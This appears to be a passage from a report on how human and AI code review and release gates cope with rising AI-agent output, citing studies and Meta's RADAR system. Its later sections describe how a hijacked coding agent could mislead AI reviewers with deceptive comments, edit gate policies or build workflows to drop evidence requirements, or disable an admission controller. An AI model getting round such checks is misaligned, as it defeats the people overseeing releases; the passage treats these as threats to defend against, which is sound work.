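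The argument for AI approval is mostly about volume. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers a target of doubling their merged pull requests with the help of AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 of its developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to do. Review changed a great deal:

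| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

By the end, about a third of the changes had no human review. Around half had only a human approval without a comment, and that share stayed about the same throughout. Some of the people who approved those changes may have read them carefully.

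The share of pull requests that the company later reverted fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it is weaker evidence that less review is safe, since He and colleagues note that reverts miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. Reverts are also a poor measure of security, because a hidden weakness doesn't lead to a revert until someone finds it.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational company, conducted in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. Some 47% said their reviews were less thorough than they wanted more often than before, and 19% said this happened less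 often. Nearly half also said code authors were now more often unable to explain a change. One developer said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only 9% of the people invited took part, so those with strong feelings about review may be overrepresented.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories from 224 organisations working on AI. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but weighting by contributor removed the gap. The rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents can't explain the whole difference.

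A rough calculation suggests that people could read everything, but it would take a lot of time. If every developer at He and colleagues' company produced 44 pull requests a month and each request needed two human reviewers, each developer would have about four reviews to do per working day. At 15 minutes each, that is an hour a day, and it would double if output doubled again. The median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey already spent six to ten hours a week on review. But 15 minutes may be too short for a large change, and a few experienced people often do most of the reviewing.

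### The case for automated review, and its limits

Meta lets software approve some code changes without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, RADAR, which puts each change through several filters. It first excludes certain kinds of code, including code that falls under financial reporting law. A statistical model then estimates the risk that the change will cause an incident, and an AI reviewer must rate the code safe with high confidence. Changes from automated sources are merged only after a delay, during which a person can reject them.

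Meta's coding agents work from prepared instructions for particular jobs, such as removing unused code. Each set of instructions must go 60 days without an incident before its changes qualify, and has a daily limit. RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and landed 331,000. These changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and engineers reverted them at a third of the rate. The system selects low-risk changes, so much of that difference would probably exist whoever reviewed them. Still, the figures show that a company can remove a large amount of routine human review without an obvious rise in failures.

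AI reviewers are also improving quickly. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. In July 2026 the best reviewer found the bug in 71.9% of cases within its first five comments, up from 47.7% for the best model five months earlier. It found 64.2% of the bugs that people had noticed only after the change was merged.

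It also missed more than a quarter of the bugs overall. Results were up to 25.5% worse on a large company's private code, where a reviewer more often needs knowledge of the wider project, and all the reviewers did worse on large changes. The best models today may do better. Some reviewers also believed misleading descriptions and code comments, which is more troubling for a release gate because a hijacked agent could write them on purpose. The benchmark contains ordinary bugs, so it doesn't measure how well the reviewers would resist an author trying to deceive them.

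AI review does not reliably reduce the load on human reviewers. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of those who answered the question said AI review had improved the quality of their reviews, but respondents who used it were no less likely than others to struggle with review volume.

For the billing program, an AI review makes sense as an additional requirement, and the agent can respond to its comments before any person looks at the change. The AI review shouldn't replace either human approval. For changes that can do little harm, a team could let AI review replace human approval, as Meta does, provided the team chooses those changes by what they can affect. File type is a poor guide, because even a text file can contain instructions that a coding agent will follow.

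### How release gates fail

A gate that only logs violations doesn't block anything. Many teams start in this mode and never turn on enforcement. Google also started with logging only. Lees and Chuvakin report that its operations team ended up spending more time fixing problems than preventing them, and that new projects now usually start enforcing after a brief trial. A log full of violations with no refusals is a sign of this problem. A team can test whether the gate is enforcing its policy by trying to deploy a harmless image that has no evidence, which the gate should refuse.

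Exceptions that never end are harder to spot, because each one probably had a good reason. Signs include exceptions with no owner or expiry date, programs that the daily check flags week after week, and a team that uses the emergency override for ordinary releases. BAB's daily check notifies people but doesn't stop the program, so it is useful only if they respond. An assessor can easily request the age of the oldest open exception.

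The most serious failure is letting an agent change the gate's policy or the build workflow, because the agent can then remove the requirement for evidence instead of forging it. At Google, changing a BAB policy is itself a code change that needs review. Koch goes further and has the gate read its policy from a location the author of the change can't write to. If the gate read the policy from the commit it was checking, a single commit could contain both the harmful code and the permission to run it.

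Public projects have often let such changes through with little scrutiny. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) examined pull requests from June and July 2025. About 4.5% of those by agents changed both the application and the files that build or deploy it. In two datasets, 43% and 56% of these mixed changes were merged without outside review, typically within about half an hour. Among contributors without write access to the repository, the odds of human review were 63.7% lower for agents than for people. Agents and working habits have since changed, and a company's own rules may be stricter, but the pattern is worrying because these files control the evidence that a gate relies on.

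An assessor can check for this failure by searching the repository's history for commits that an agent's account made to the policy or workflow files without the file owners' approval. The assessor can also test for it directly by having the agent propose a harmless edit to the policy, such as a new comment, and then try to merge it. The agent should be able to propose the edit but not merge it.

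GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a rule that requires reviews based on file path, such as two reviews from the security team for any change to authentication files. The same rule can protect the gate's policy and the build workflow. Lees and Chuvakin also advise keeping the policy, the list of trusted signers and the attestations in three separate cloud projects, so that someone who gains control of one doesn't also control the others.

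Workflows need protection when they run as well as when someone edits them. GitHub normally requires a person's approval before it runs workflows on changes Copilot pushes. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that removes this requirement. Before enabling it, a team should make sure those workflows can't access release credentials.

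File rules can't stop an agent whose account has administrator rights over the cluster from switching off the admission controller, because it can do so without touching the repository. The assessor therefore also needs a list of accounts with those rights.
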